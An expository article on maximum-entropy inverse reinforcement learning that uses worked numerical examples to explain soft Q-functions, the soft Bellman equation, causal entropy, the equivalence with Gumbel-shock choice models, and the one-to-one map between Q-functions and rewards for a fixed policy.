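# How a policy determines a reward: Q-functions and rewards in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

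## Rewards, policies and soft values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a program, can learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a reward and finds a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. The Q-function, which links rewards to policies, scores an action by its immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, exact equations relate the policy, Q-function and reward. Engineers rely on these equations when they derive a reward from a trained Q-function or language model.

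### A world with two states

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. For example, a freelance translator wakes up each morning in one of two states, rested or tired, and chooses one of two actions, to work or to rest. Working leaves her tired the next morning and resting leaves her rested, whichever state she started in. The dynamics P(s'|s,a) give the probability that the world moves to state s' after action a in state s. In this example every probability is 0 or 1, but in general they can lie in between. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

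The reward r(s,a) is log 10, about 2.303, when the translator works rested, and zero for the other three combinations of state and action. Working tired earns nothing because she has to redo those translations without pay. All logarithms here are natural, and using log 10 makes the later calculations come out exactly. The discount γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward once for each day it is delayed. The translator's γ is 1/2.

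A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Its discounted return is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is today's reward and r₁ is tomorrow's. The discount γ keeps this endless sum finite. If the translator works whenever she is rested and rests whenever she is tired, she earns log 10 every second day. With γ = 1/2, her return from a rested morning is log 10 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 3.070. From a tired morning it is half that, 1.535, and no policy does better from either state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an optimal agent in this ordinary theory typically uses a single action in each state and that its choice does not vary smoothly when the reward changes, both of which cause trouble later on.

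### The entropy bonus

The entropy of a policy in a state is H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. With two actions, the largest value is log 2, about 0.693. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus of λH to the reward at every step, where the temperature λ is the weight of the entropy relative to the reward.

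Two quantities then describe how well any policy π does, good or bad. The soft value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward plus entropy bonus from state s onwards. The soft Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the reward of one action now plus the discounted expected soft value of the next state. Each determines the other:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s')]

V^π(s) = E[Q^π(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)]

The first expectation is over next states drawn from the dynamics, and the second is over actions drawn from the policy. The average of −λ log π(a|s) is the entropy bonus λH. V includes the bonus for the current choice but Q does not, because Q is the value of an action the agent has already picked. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both equations correctly, but its written-out sum for Q starts the entropy terms one step too early, which contradicts them.

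Suppose λ = 1 and the translator tosses a fair coin every morning to decide whether to work or rest. She receives an entropy bonus of log 2 each day, for a discounted total of 2 log 2 = 1.386. Her expected discounted reward is 1.727 from a rested start and 0.576 from a tired one, so her soft values are 3.113 and 1.962. Working when rested and resting when tired, which is optimal without the entropy bonus, has no entropy, so its soft values are just its returns, 3.070 and 1.535. At this temperature, tossing the coin therefore has a higher soft value from either start.

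The entropy bonus has practical uses. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, wanted robots to learn many ways of doing a task rather than one, which helps with exploration and later retraining. In inverse problems, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the bonus lets a model treat a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes, which people often make. The bonus doesn't commit the agent to behaving randomly for its own sake because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, the Q-value of a clearly better action can outweigh the entropy term.

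How strongly the optimal policy favors better actions depends on the ratio of reward to temperature. Doubling both leaves the policy unchanged, while doubling only the reward makes it more deterministic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the scale of the reward has no effect on the optimal policy. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) treats this difference as a practical problem, because a badly chosen temperature can badly degrade performance. The dependence on the ratio simplifies the theory, since one can set λ = 1 and measure rewards in units of the temperature.

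### The best policy in a single state

Which policy maximises reward plus entropy bonus? Consider one state by itself, where each action a has a fixed score x_a and the agent picks probabilities p_a so as to maximise

Σ p_a x_a + λH(p).

The first term is linear in p and on its own would put all the probability on the highest score. The entropy term is strictly concave and pulls towards an even spread, so there is exactly one maximum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, finds it with a Lagrange multiplier η that keeps the probabilities summing to one. With the temperature written in, setting the derivative with respect to p_a to zero gives

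x_a − λ log p_a − λ − η = 0.

Since λ and η are the same for every action, log p_a equals x_a/λ plus a constant, and the best probabilities are

p_a = exp(x_a/λ) / Σ_b exp(x_b/λ).

This is the softmax rule. Taking its logarithm and rearranging shows that x_a − λ log p_a is the same number for every action, λ log Σ_b exp(x_b/λ), which is called the log-sum-exp. The objective is the average of x_a − λ log p_a over actions, so this number is also the highest value the agent can reach.

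On a rested morning, the translator's true scores are log 30 = 3.401 for working and log 6 = 1.792 for resting, as the next part shows. With λ = 1 the exponentials are 30 and 6, so she works with probability 30/36 = 5/6 and the log-sum-exp is log 36 = 3.584. Her expected score of 3.133 and her entropy of 0.451 also add up to 3.584. The same sum would be 3.401 if she always worked and 3.290 if she tossed a coin.

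With the two scores held fixed, the temperature changes the result as follows:

| Temperature λ | Probability of working | Log-sum-exp value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.691 | 4.140 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 3.584 |
| 0.5 | 0.962 | 3.421 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999999 | 3.401 |

As λ goes to zero, the softmax comes to choose only the best action, and the log-sum-exp approaches the highest score. For n actions, the log-sum-exp lies between the highest score and that score plus λ log n, a standard bound that Gao and Pavel derive in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (2017).

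In a single state, two equally good actions get equal probability at every temperature. Over many steps, two actions with the same ordinary value can get different probabilities, even as the temperature λ approaches zero, because they may lead to futures that offer different amounts of entropy. Their soft scores then differ by an amount proportional to λ, and the softmax divides the scores by λ, so the difference doesn't shrink as λ does. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer et al., 2025) modifies the procedure so that it provably converges to a particular optimal policy as the temperature vanishes. In one version, that policy chooses uniformly among all the optimal actions.

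### The soft Bellman equation

In a process with many steps, the score of an action has to include the future. Write Q* and V* for the soft Q-function and soft value of the soft-optimal policy, the one with the highest soft value in every state. If the agent will act soft-optimally from tomorrow on, then today's decision is a single-state problem whose scores are Q*(s,a). The solution just derived carries over directly:

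π(a|s) = exp((Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/λ), with V*(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q*(s,a)/λ).

Putting this V* into the definition of the soft Q-function gives the soft Bellman equation, whose roots lie in older work on control and on economic choice:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[λ log Σ_a' exp(Q*(s',a')/λ)].

The formula E[Q − λ log π] gives the soft value of every policy π. The log-sum-exp formula gives the same value only when π is the softmax of Q, which is when π is soft-optimal.

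The equation has an exact solution for the translator. On a rested morning, working scores log 30 and resting log 6, so V* is log 36 = 3.584. On a tired morning, working scores log 3 and resting log 6, so V* is log 9 = 2.197. For example, working while rested earns log 10 and leads to a tired morning, so its score is log 10 + ½ log 9 = log 10 + log 3 = log 30. Her soft-optimal policy is to work with probability 5/6 when rested and to rest with probability 2/3 when tired. In both states, V* is higher than the soft values of the coin and the strict schedule.

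A softmax over the ordinary Q-values, which leave out future entropy, would give slightly different probabilities, 0.823 and 0.683 instead of 0.833 and 0.667. Haarnoja and colleagues emphasise this difference in their 2017 paper. A soft-optimal agent steers towards states where it will have room to randomise later, whereas an agent that only randomises at the current step does not.

The equation has at most one solution. Its right-hand side maps any guess for Q to a new guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most ε at every state and action.

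1. Adding ε to every score in a state raises the log-sum-exp by exactly ε, and raising any score never lowers it. The log-sum-exps of the two guesses therefore differ by at most ε.
2. Averaging over next states cannot enlarge the difference.
3. The reward is the same in both cases and cancels, and the discount multiplies what remains by γ.

The new guesses thus differ by at most γε. An operation that shrinks all distances like this is called a contraction. If there were two solutions, the operation would leave both unchanged, so the distance d between them would satisfy d ≤ γd. For γ below 1, this forces d = 0, so the two solutions are the same. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists and that repeating the operation from any starting guess converges to it. In the translator's world, γ = 1/2, so the largest error must at least halve with each repetition. From a starting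 guess of Q = 0, it falls from 3.40 to 1.45, then to 0.58 and 0.28.

The same argument works for a fixed policy π if E[Q − λ log π] replaces the log-sum-exp, so each reward has exactly one soft Q-function under a given policy. Haarnoja et al. (2018) use this argument to compute the soft Q-function of the current policy.

### From behaviour back to reward

Everything so far assumed a known reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the reverse problem for machine learning, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Kang lists people who face this problem in practice, including economists who watch workers choose between job offers and engineers who record expert drivers. Copying the behaviour would often be easier, but a copy is tied to the circumstances in which it was recorded. Cao and colleagues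 stress that one needs the reward to predict what the agent will do when those circumstances change.

Anyone who watches the translator for long enough can estimate her policy and her dynamics by counting how often she works in each state and what happens next, so it is fair to assume that the observer knows both exactly and to ask what reward they imply. This separates the statistical problem of estimating the policy and dynamics from the logical problem of inferring the reward from them.

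Without the entropy bonus, an agent's actions imply very little about its reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for every action in every state and the discount factor is 1/2. Every policy then earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that no single experiment can exclude a constant reward. Conversely, an indifferent agent may behave in any way, so it may act exactly like one with a definite goal.

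Ruling out constant rewards would not help much. Cao and colleagues describe another construction, which gives a positive reward to the observed action in each state and zero to all other actions. If the positive reward is the same in every state, the observed policy is always optimal, because no policy can collect more than that amount per step. In the translator's world, the positive rewards can even differ between states, because her only alternative to the observed action is to stay in the same state and delay the next reward. An observer who sees her strict schedule therefore cannot tell whether she values a rested day's work at a hundredth of a unit or a thousand units.

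The entropy bonus changes this, because the action probabilities now depend on how much better one action is than another. Under a constant reward, the soft-optimal translator would work or rest with equal probability every morning, so an observer who sees her work on five rested mornings out of six can rule that reward out. If the reward for working while rested were log 33 (about 3.497) instead of log 10, she would work on eleven rested mornings out of twelve and rest on three tired ones out of four. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) extends the remedy to other strongly convex penalties on the policy, with the stated aim of keeping arbitrary constant rewards from explaining an expert's behaviour. All of this assumes that the observer knows the temperature and that the agent is soft-optimal. Even then, Cao and colleagues prove that more than one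 reward is consistent with the policy.

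## Where the soft Bellman relation came from

Two research communities derived the soft Bellman equation in different ways while trying to infer rewards from recorded behaviour. Econometricians derived it in the 1980s by adding random shocks to an agent's rewards. Brian Ziebart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had derived it by 2010, while looking for the most random behaviour compatible with a set of demonstrations. Cao and colleagues trace the problem of inferring rewards back further, to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal policies.

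### Matching a driver's routes

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues set out to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They described each stretch of road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and assumed that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features. If f(τ) lists the total of each feature along a path τ, and θ lists the weights, the reward of the path is θ·f(τ).

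Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown in 2004 that a model that matches the driver's expected values of these totals, or feature counts, also has the same expected reward. This holds whatever the true weights θ are, because the expected reward is θ times the expected counts. But many distributions over routes have the same expected counts. For example, a driver who averages two left turns per trip may make two on every trip, or none on half of them and four on the rest. Ziebart and colleagues chose among these distributions by the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. They took the one with the highest entropy, since any other would imply preferences that the counts do not support.

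The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the matching condition into a term θ·E[f(τ)], with one multiplier for each feature. For a fixed θ, the problem is then to maximise an expected score plus an entropy, as in the single-state problem, except that the agent picks a whole path at once. The answer is again a softmax:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The multipliers, which entered only to enforce the matching condition, have become the weights of a reward. To find them, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that the drivers' routes contain more of than the model's routes do, and lowers the weight in the opposite case. These steps also increase the likelihood of the demonstrated paths.

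Suppose the translator plans for only two mornings, starts rested and does not discount. She earns log 10 if she works on one or both mornings, and nothing if she rests on both. The exponentials of the four paths' total rewards are 10, 10, 10 and 1, so she works on the first morning with probability 20/31. A road network has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards. On the translator's last morning, the exponentials sum to 11 if she is rested and 2 if she is tired. Working on the first morning therefore has weight 10 × 2 = 20 and resting has weight 1 × 11 = 11, which gives 20/31 again. Taking logarithms of this calculation gives the soft Bellman recursion, in which log 11 and log 2 are the soft values of being rested and tired on the last morning.

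The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a forecast of the fastest route. The next best method, at 77.7%, used weights from a model that chooses each turn by a softmax over the ordinary value of the best route onwards. This turn-by-turn model is biased by how routes overlap. If three equally good routes lead to the destination and two of them share their first road, it gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, whereas the path model gives each route a third. The path model matched only slightly more distance than the turn-by-turn model, but it raised the average log probability of the drivers' routes from −7.91 to −6.85, making them nearly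 three times as probable on a geometric average.

### Paying for luck

In a road network, each turn has only one possible result. When the dynamics are random, a path depends on chance as well as on choice. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues accounted for this by multiplying exp(θ·f(τ)) by the probability of each transition along the path. They presented the formula as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

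Gleave and Toyer show what can go wrong elsewhere with an example they simplified from Ziebart's later thesis. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal worth 1, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the formula gives the safe path a weight of e, the successful shortcut e/2 and the failed shortcut e⁻¹⁰⁰/2. Normalizing these weights gives probabilities of two thirds, one third and practically zero. No policy can produce these probabilities, because the shortcut fails as often as it succeeds. An agent that took the shortcut a third of the time would have an expected reward of about −15.8. A soft-optimal agent compares the expected rewards of the two options, 1 and −49.5, and takes the shortcut with probability of about 10⁻²².

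The backward recursion shows where the two calculations part:

2008 path model: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

Soft Bellman equation: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')]

Both are written here without discounting and with λ = 1. If the next state is certain, they agree. Otherwise, by Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of the average exponential exceeds the plain average, and a good possible outcome can keep the score high even when another is terrible. For the shortcut, the path model's score is 1 − log 2, or 0.307, the same as if the agent were certain to succeed but had log 2 subtracted from its reward.

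The exact formula in the 2008 paper has the same defect as its approximation. It treats the result of every possible action as fixed in advance by chance, applies the path softmax to each resulting deterministic world, and averages over all such worlds. The agent therefore acts as if it knew how every action would turn out, which no real agent does. In half of the worlds the shortcut works, and the agent takes it with probability one half. In the other half it fails, and the agent almost never takes it. On average, the agent takes a successful shortcut a quarter of the time and almost never takes a failed one.

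### Causal entropy

Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), introduced that principle for settings where information arrives over time. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) set out the theory. The repair changes which entropy the model maximises.

The entropy of a whole path is the entropy of the agent's choices plus the entropy of the world's transitions. A model that maximises the total therefore leans towards actions with uncertain results, even if the demonstrator has no taste for them. One could instead measure the entropy of the actions given the complete sequence of states, but this uses information from the future. The translator's state tomorrow reveals what she did today, so given all her states, every choice except the last has zero entropy,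 even if she decides by tossing a coin. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has happened by the time the agent takes it:

H(A‖S) = Σ_t H(A_t | S_1, …, S_t, A_1, …, A_{t−1}).

For a policy that depends only on the present state, the causal entropy is the expected sum of the entropies H in the entropy bonus. Maximising it while matching the demonstrator's feature counts therefore leads to the previous section's objective of expected reward plus entropy bonus, once multipliers θ replace the matching condition. The soft Bellman recursion solves this problem backwards from the last step. Because the agent must choose an action before the next state is drawn, the action's score contains the plain average of the next soft values, so a terrible possible outcome now lowers the score even when a lucky one is also possible.

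Ziebart and colleagues derive the recursion without a discount, while Gleave and Toyer include one. Gleave and Toyer differentiate the whole objective with respect to each action probability. For each state, a multiplier makes the action probabilities sum to one. They divide this multiplier by the discounted probability of being in that state, and the result determines the state's soft value.

The 2010 paper also gives a statistical reason for the choice. Among all predictors that use only the information revealed so far, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case log loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual actions. This guarantee depends on knowing the dynamics and the demonstrator's expected feature counts.

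In a helicopter simulation, the researchers learned a cost from five noisy attempts at hovering, each 100 steps long. The controller that was optimal for this learned cost did better than the demonstrations under the original cost. A rival method that looks for a cost under which the demonstrations are optimal did poorly, since no cost made the noisy flights optimal. The experiment shows that the method can learn from imperfect demonstrations, but it doesn't measure how much the causal form of entropy contributed, because the comparison left out the 2008 path model.

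### Was the demonstrator short-sighted?

Cao and colleagues criticize the 2008 formula for a different reason. The probability of a path under any policy is a product of transition probabilities and action probabilities. If one compares this product with the path model factor by factor, π(a|s) must be proportional to exp r(s,a), which does not include future rewards. They conclude that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, who considers only immediate rewards.

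The two-morning example limits this conclusion. A myopic translator would work on the first morning with probability 10/11, or 0.909. The path model gives 20/31, or 0.645, because it includes the tired morning that follows. Gleave and Toyer prove that a far-sighted, soft-optimal agent produces the same paths as the path model when the next state is certain and there is no discount. For such an agent, log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s). Along a path the values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting state, which is the path's log-probability under the path model. With a discount, the values still cancel if each log π is weighted by γ^t, but the weighted sum is no longer the log-probability of the path.

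The charge of myopia applies to a policy read off from the separate factors. That policy is soft-optimal when the sum of exp r(s,a) over actions is the same in every state, because all states then have the same soft value and planning makes no difference. The translator's sums are 11 and 2, so they don't meet this condition. Yet Cao and colleagues prove that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward with a constant value function. Observed behaviour will therefore never contradict an analyst's assumption of myopia, even if the inferred reward is wrong.

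### The economists' random shocks

Economists had a model with the same equations long before this work. John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who managed bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided when to replace each engine. Zurcher sometimes treated buses with the same mileage differently, which Rust attributed to information that Zurcher had but the data did not record.

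In such a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is r(s,a) plus a private shock ε_a. He sees today's shocks before he chooses, then takes the action with the highest total value. His choice is therefore deterministic given the shocks, and looks random only to an observer who cannot see them. The shocks are usually assumed to be independent across actions and dates and to follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail that statisticians use to model the largest of many random quantities.

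Kang proves that this model and the entropy bonus lead to the same policy. Let x_a be the score of action a before its shock, and let S = Σ_a exp(x_a). A Gumbel shock with mean zero and unit scale is below a number z with probability exp(−exp(−z − c)), where c is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

1. The total x_a + ε_a is below z with probability exp(−exp(x_a) exp(−z − c)). Since the shocks are independent, the probability that all the totals are below z is the product over actions, exp(−S exp(−z − c)).
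2. This is the distribution of a single score, log S, with one shock added. The highest total therefore has an expected value of log S, the log-sum-exp.
3. For action a to win at the level z, its own total must equal z and the others must be below it. Adding up over all z, with u = exp(−z − c), gives exp(x_a) ∫₀^∞ exp(−Su) du = exp(x_a)/S. This is the softmax.
4. Tomorrow's shocks are still unknown today, so the value of reaching a state tomorrow is the expected highest total there. By step 2 this is the log-sum-exp of tomorrow's scores, and the scores obey the soft Bellman equation.

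The entropy bonus equals the expected shock of the chosen action. When action a has the highest total, the expected value of its shock is −log π(a|s), because the expected highest total is log S whichever action attains it. On a rested morning, the translator's shock averages 0.182 when she works and 1.792 when she rests. The second average is larger because she rests on only one such morning in six, usually when resting is unusually attractive. Weighted by how often she takes each action, the average is 0.451, which is her entropy.

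Shocks with a nonzero mean shift all the scores equally and leave the policy unchanged, and multiplying the shocks by λ corresponds to a temperature of λ. Kang concludes that an analyst cannot distinguish the two models using records of states and actions. The analyst can therefore apply results from one model to the other without deciding whether people randomise or respond to private circumstances. This equivalence depends on the assumptions about the shocks, however. Step 4 fails if a translator who feels unusually keen on work today is likely to feel the same tomorrow, because today's shock then helps predict tomorrow's.

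### From choice probabilities back to values

Rust estimated his model with two nested loops. The inner loop solves the Bellman equation for each trial reward, and the outer loop adjusts the reward until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones. Ziebart's algorithms have the same structure. The inner loop requires a lot of computation when there are many states.

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way around it in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993). They showed that the probabilities of an agent's choices determine the differences between the values of those choices. With Gumbel shocks, one only has to take logarithms:

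Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = log π(a|s) − log π(b|s).

The translator works on five rested mornings out of six, so working must be worth log 5 more to her than resting. On tired mornings, resting is worth log 2 more. An economist can estimate her choice probabilities directly from the data and treat the policy as known. The soft values under any trial reward then satisfy V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s)(r(s,a) − log π(a|s) + γE[V(s')]), a system of linear equations with no log-sum-exp. The economist can solve it to evaluate the observed policy instead of searching for an optimal one.

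The same formula gives only the differences between Q-values within a state, not their level. Because today's Q-values contain tomorrow's soft values, the unknown levels affect the inferred rewards. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that choice data do not determine the rewards, even when the economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. They obtained unique rewards by assuming the reward of one reference action in each state.

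This result also applies to the principle of maximum causal entropy. The principle resolves a different ambiguity by selecting one policy among the many that match the demonstrator's feature counts. If the features are rich enough to describe every reward function, several sets of weights θ lead to that policy.

### Turning the Bellman equation around

All these methods start from a trial reward and calculate values. One can also start from the values and solve for the reward, since rearranging the definition of the soft Q-function gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. For working while rested, the translator's Q-value is log 30 and half of tomorrow's soft value is log 3. Subtracting gives the reward, log 10, without any planning.

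Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Emanuel Todorov used an inversion of this kind in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (2010). Their agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, rather than through a separate set of actions, and is penalized for departing from the passive dynamics p(s'|s), which describe how the state changes without the agent's control. The optimal probabilities are proportional to p(s'|s) exp V(s'), so they could estimate V from observed transitions by maximum likelihood. The reward depends only on the state, and without discounting it follows from V as r(s) = V(s) − log Σ p(s'|s) exp V(s').

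Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin worked with ordinary Q-functions, without an entropy bonus, in *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their operator computes a reward by subtracting the discounted expected value of the best next action from the Q-value: r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[max Q(s',a')]. Any Q-function that ranks the demonstrated actions highest therefore yields a reward under which those actions are optimal. Applied to the translator's soft Q-function, the operator would return 2.505 for working rested instead of 2.303, and small positive rewards for the other three combinations, whose true rewards are zero. An inversion recovers the right reward only if it calculates future value the same way as the Q-function.

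By 2021, the soft Bellman equation and the idea of inverting a Bellman equation were both established. *IQ-Learn*, by Divyansh Garg and colleagues, combined them for rewards that depend on states and actions. It used an arbitrary fixed policy and replaced the maximum with that policy's soft value. This gives a one-to-one map between Q-functions and rewards, which the paper used to search over Q-functions instead of rewards.

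## The one-to-one map between Q and reward for a fixed policy

A Bellman equation is easiest to invert when the agent's policy is already settled. Suppose an agent follows a known policy π, good or bad, and Q is a table with one number for each state and action. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, call the operation that turns Q into a reward the inverse soft Bellman operator and write it as T^π:

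(T^πQ)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V^π(s')], with V^π(s) = E[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

The temperature is 1 here; at any other temperature, λ log π replaces log π.

This formula turns any table of numbers into a reward. By Lemma 3.2 of *IQ-Learn*, the table is the soft Q-function of that reward under π, and no other table gives the same reward. In the paper's terms, T^π is bijective for a fixed policy π, and for any reward r, Q = (T^π)⁻¹r is the unique solution of Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V^π(s')].

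### Tossing a coin in two states

The translator's reward made her soft-optimal probabilities simple fractions. The policy in the next example is not optimal, so the reward can be simpler. There are two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions, stay and switch. Stay keeps the agent in its current state, and switch moves it to the other. The discount γ is 0.5. Staying in B earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The agent chooses each action with probability 1/2 at every step, so its entropy bonus per step is log 2, or about 0.693.

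Under this policy the two soft values satisfy

V(A) = 0.693 + ¼V(A) + ¼V(B)

V(B) = 0.693 + ½ + ¼V(A) + ¼V(B).

V(B) exceeds V(A) by exactly ½, with V(A) = 1.636 and V(B) = 2.136. Adding half of the next state's soft value to each reward gives the Q-values: 0.818 for staying in A, 1.068 for switching from A, 2.068 for staying in B and 0.818 for switching from B.

T^π reverses the last step. For staying in B it gives a reward of 2.068 − ½ × 2.136 = 1, and for the other three state-action pairs it gives zero. Starting from only the Q-values and the policy also requires computing V first, which is a one-line calculation for each state. In B, the average of the two Q-values is 1.443, and adding the entropy of 0.693 gives V(B) = 2.136.

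### The proof

Garg and colleagues prove the lemma by writing Q, r and log π as vectors with one entry for each state-action pair. The matrix P^π averages over the next state and action. The (s,a) entry of P^πx is the expected value of x(s',a'), where s' is sampled from the dynamics and a' from the policy. In the two-state world, the row for switching from A has ½ in each of the two columns for B and zeros elsewhere.

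1. The soft value of a state is the average of Q − log π over the policy's actions there, so the column of expected next soft values is P^π(Q − log π). If r = T^πQ, then r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π).
2. Subtract log π from both sides. With X = Q − log π, the equation becomes r − log π = (I − γP^π)X, where I is the identity matrix.
3. The matrix I − γP^π has an inverse. Each row of P^π is a set of probabilities that sum to one, so multiplying by P^π can never enlarge the biggest entry of a column. If two different columns X gave the same left-hand side, their difference d would satisfy d = γP^πd, which forces d = 0 when γ is below 1, as in the contraction argument. The inverse is the Neumann series I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …
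4. Solving for X and adding log π back gives

Q = (I − γP^π)⁻¹(r − log π) + log π.

Every reward r therefore comes from exactly one Q. Rearranging step 1 gives the Bellman equation for π, so this Q is the soft Q-function of r under π.

The lemma follows directly from the contraction argument for a fixed policy, which shows that each reward has exactly one soft Q-function, and the definition of T^π, which gives exactly one reward for each Q. The matrix proof adds an explicit formula. The term γᵏ(P^π)ᵏ(r − log π) in the series is the discounted reward and entropy bonus that the agent expects k steps from now.

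For switching from A in the two-state world, the first term is 0.6931, because the reward is zero and −log π is log 2. The next step is in B, where reward plus bonus averages 1.1931, and the discount of ½ reduces this to 0.5966. After that, all four state-action pairs are equally likely, with an average of 0.9431. The remaining discounts ¼ + ⅛ + … sum to ½, so these steps contribute 0.4716. The total is 1.7613, and adding log π, which is −0.6931, gives 1.068, as before.

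The last log π term, which is easy to omit, removes the entropy bonus for the current action. Without it, all four Q-values would be too high by 0.693, and T^π would return rewards too high by half that amount.

### Known dynamics and a known discount

The dynamics enter the proof through P^π, so an observer who has the right Q-values but the wrong dynamics recovers the wrong reward. Suppose the observer believes that an attempt to stay in B fails one time in ten and lands the agent in A. The expected next soft value is 0.9 × 2.136 + 0.1 × 1.636 = 2.086, and the observer recovers a reward of 1.025 for staying in B instead of 1.

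Observed transitions can replace a model of the dynamics. Garg and colleagues compute Q(s,a) − γV^π(s') for each observed transition, and the average over next states is the reward r(s,a). If staying in B failed one time in ten and the Q-values were the same, nine in ten transitions would give 1 and one in ten would give 1.25, for an average of 1.025. A single transition is enough only when the next state is certain. Garg and colleagues also consider the dependence on dynamics a limitation, because it means a recovered reward can't simply be moved to another environment.

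The discount matters at least as much. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 while keeping the same Q-values lowers the reward for staying in B to 0.145 and makes the other three rewards negative. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) list many methods that assume the expert's discount is known. They prove that in ordinary reinforcement learning, without an entropy bonus, the set of rewards consistent with an expert's policy depends on both the discount and the dynamics.

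Xu and colleagues' main finding is that when demonstrations are scarce, a discount below the true one often leads to a policy closer to the expert's. Fewer policies can be optimal for a short-sighted agent, so the learner has less scope to overfit. They therefore choose the discount by cross-validation, along with the reward. A discount chosen this way may predict well without being the expert's, in which case the reward that goes with it need not be the expert's either.

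Even with the right discount, the one-to-one map from Q to reward can magnify errors. If every Q-value is off by at most ε, the recovered rewards can be off by up to (1 + γ)ε. At γ = 0.99, an agent that earns about 1 per step has Q-values of around 100, so a 1% error in Q is about as large as the per-step reward.

### What happens without discounting

The lemma is false when γ = 1 and the world never ends. Adding the same constant to every Q-value raises every soft value by that constant, and the two changes cancel in T^π, so many Q-functions give the same reward. Some rewards also have no Q-function. The coin-tossing agent collects an average of 0.25 in reward and 0.693 in entropy per step, and their undiscounted sum is infinite. A finite Q exists only if the long-run average reward cancels the entropy bonus, so here the reward would have to average −0.693 per step.

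The one-to-one map also holds without a discount if the horizon is finite. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) needs this case because developers typically train language models from human feedback without a discount. In its setting, a state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or a piece of one), and the text ends at a terminal state, after which all rewards are zero. The paper proves that rewards and soft-optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in this setting.

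Two different rewards always have different soft-optimal Q-functions. Working backwards from the ends of texts, we reach a first place where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so the soft value of the next state is the same under both. Since Q is the reward plus that soft value, the two Q-functions differ at that place.

Rafailov and colleagues note that this proof fails in general decision processes because it relies on the agent never returning to an earlier state. But in any problem with a fixed number of steps, including the number of steps left in the state rules out returns, and the backward argument then works for a fixed policy as well as for a soft-optimal one. The argument also needs the value at the end to be zero, which removes the free constant that prevents a one-to-one map in problems that never end.

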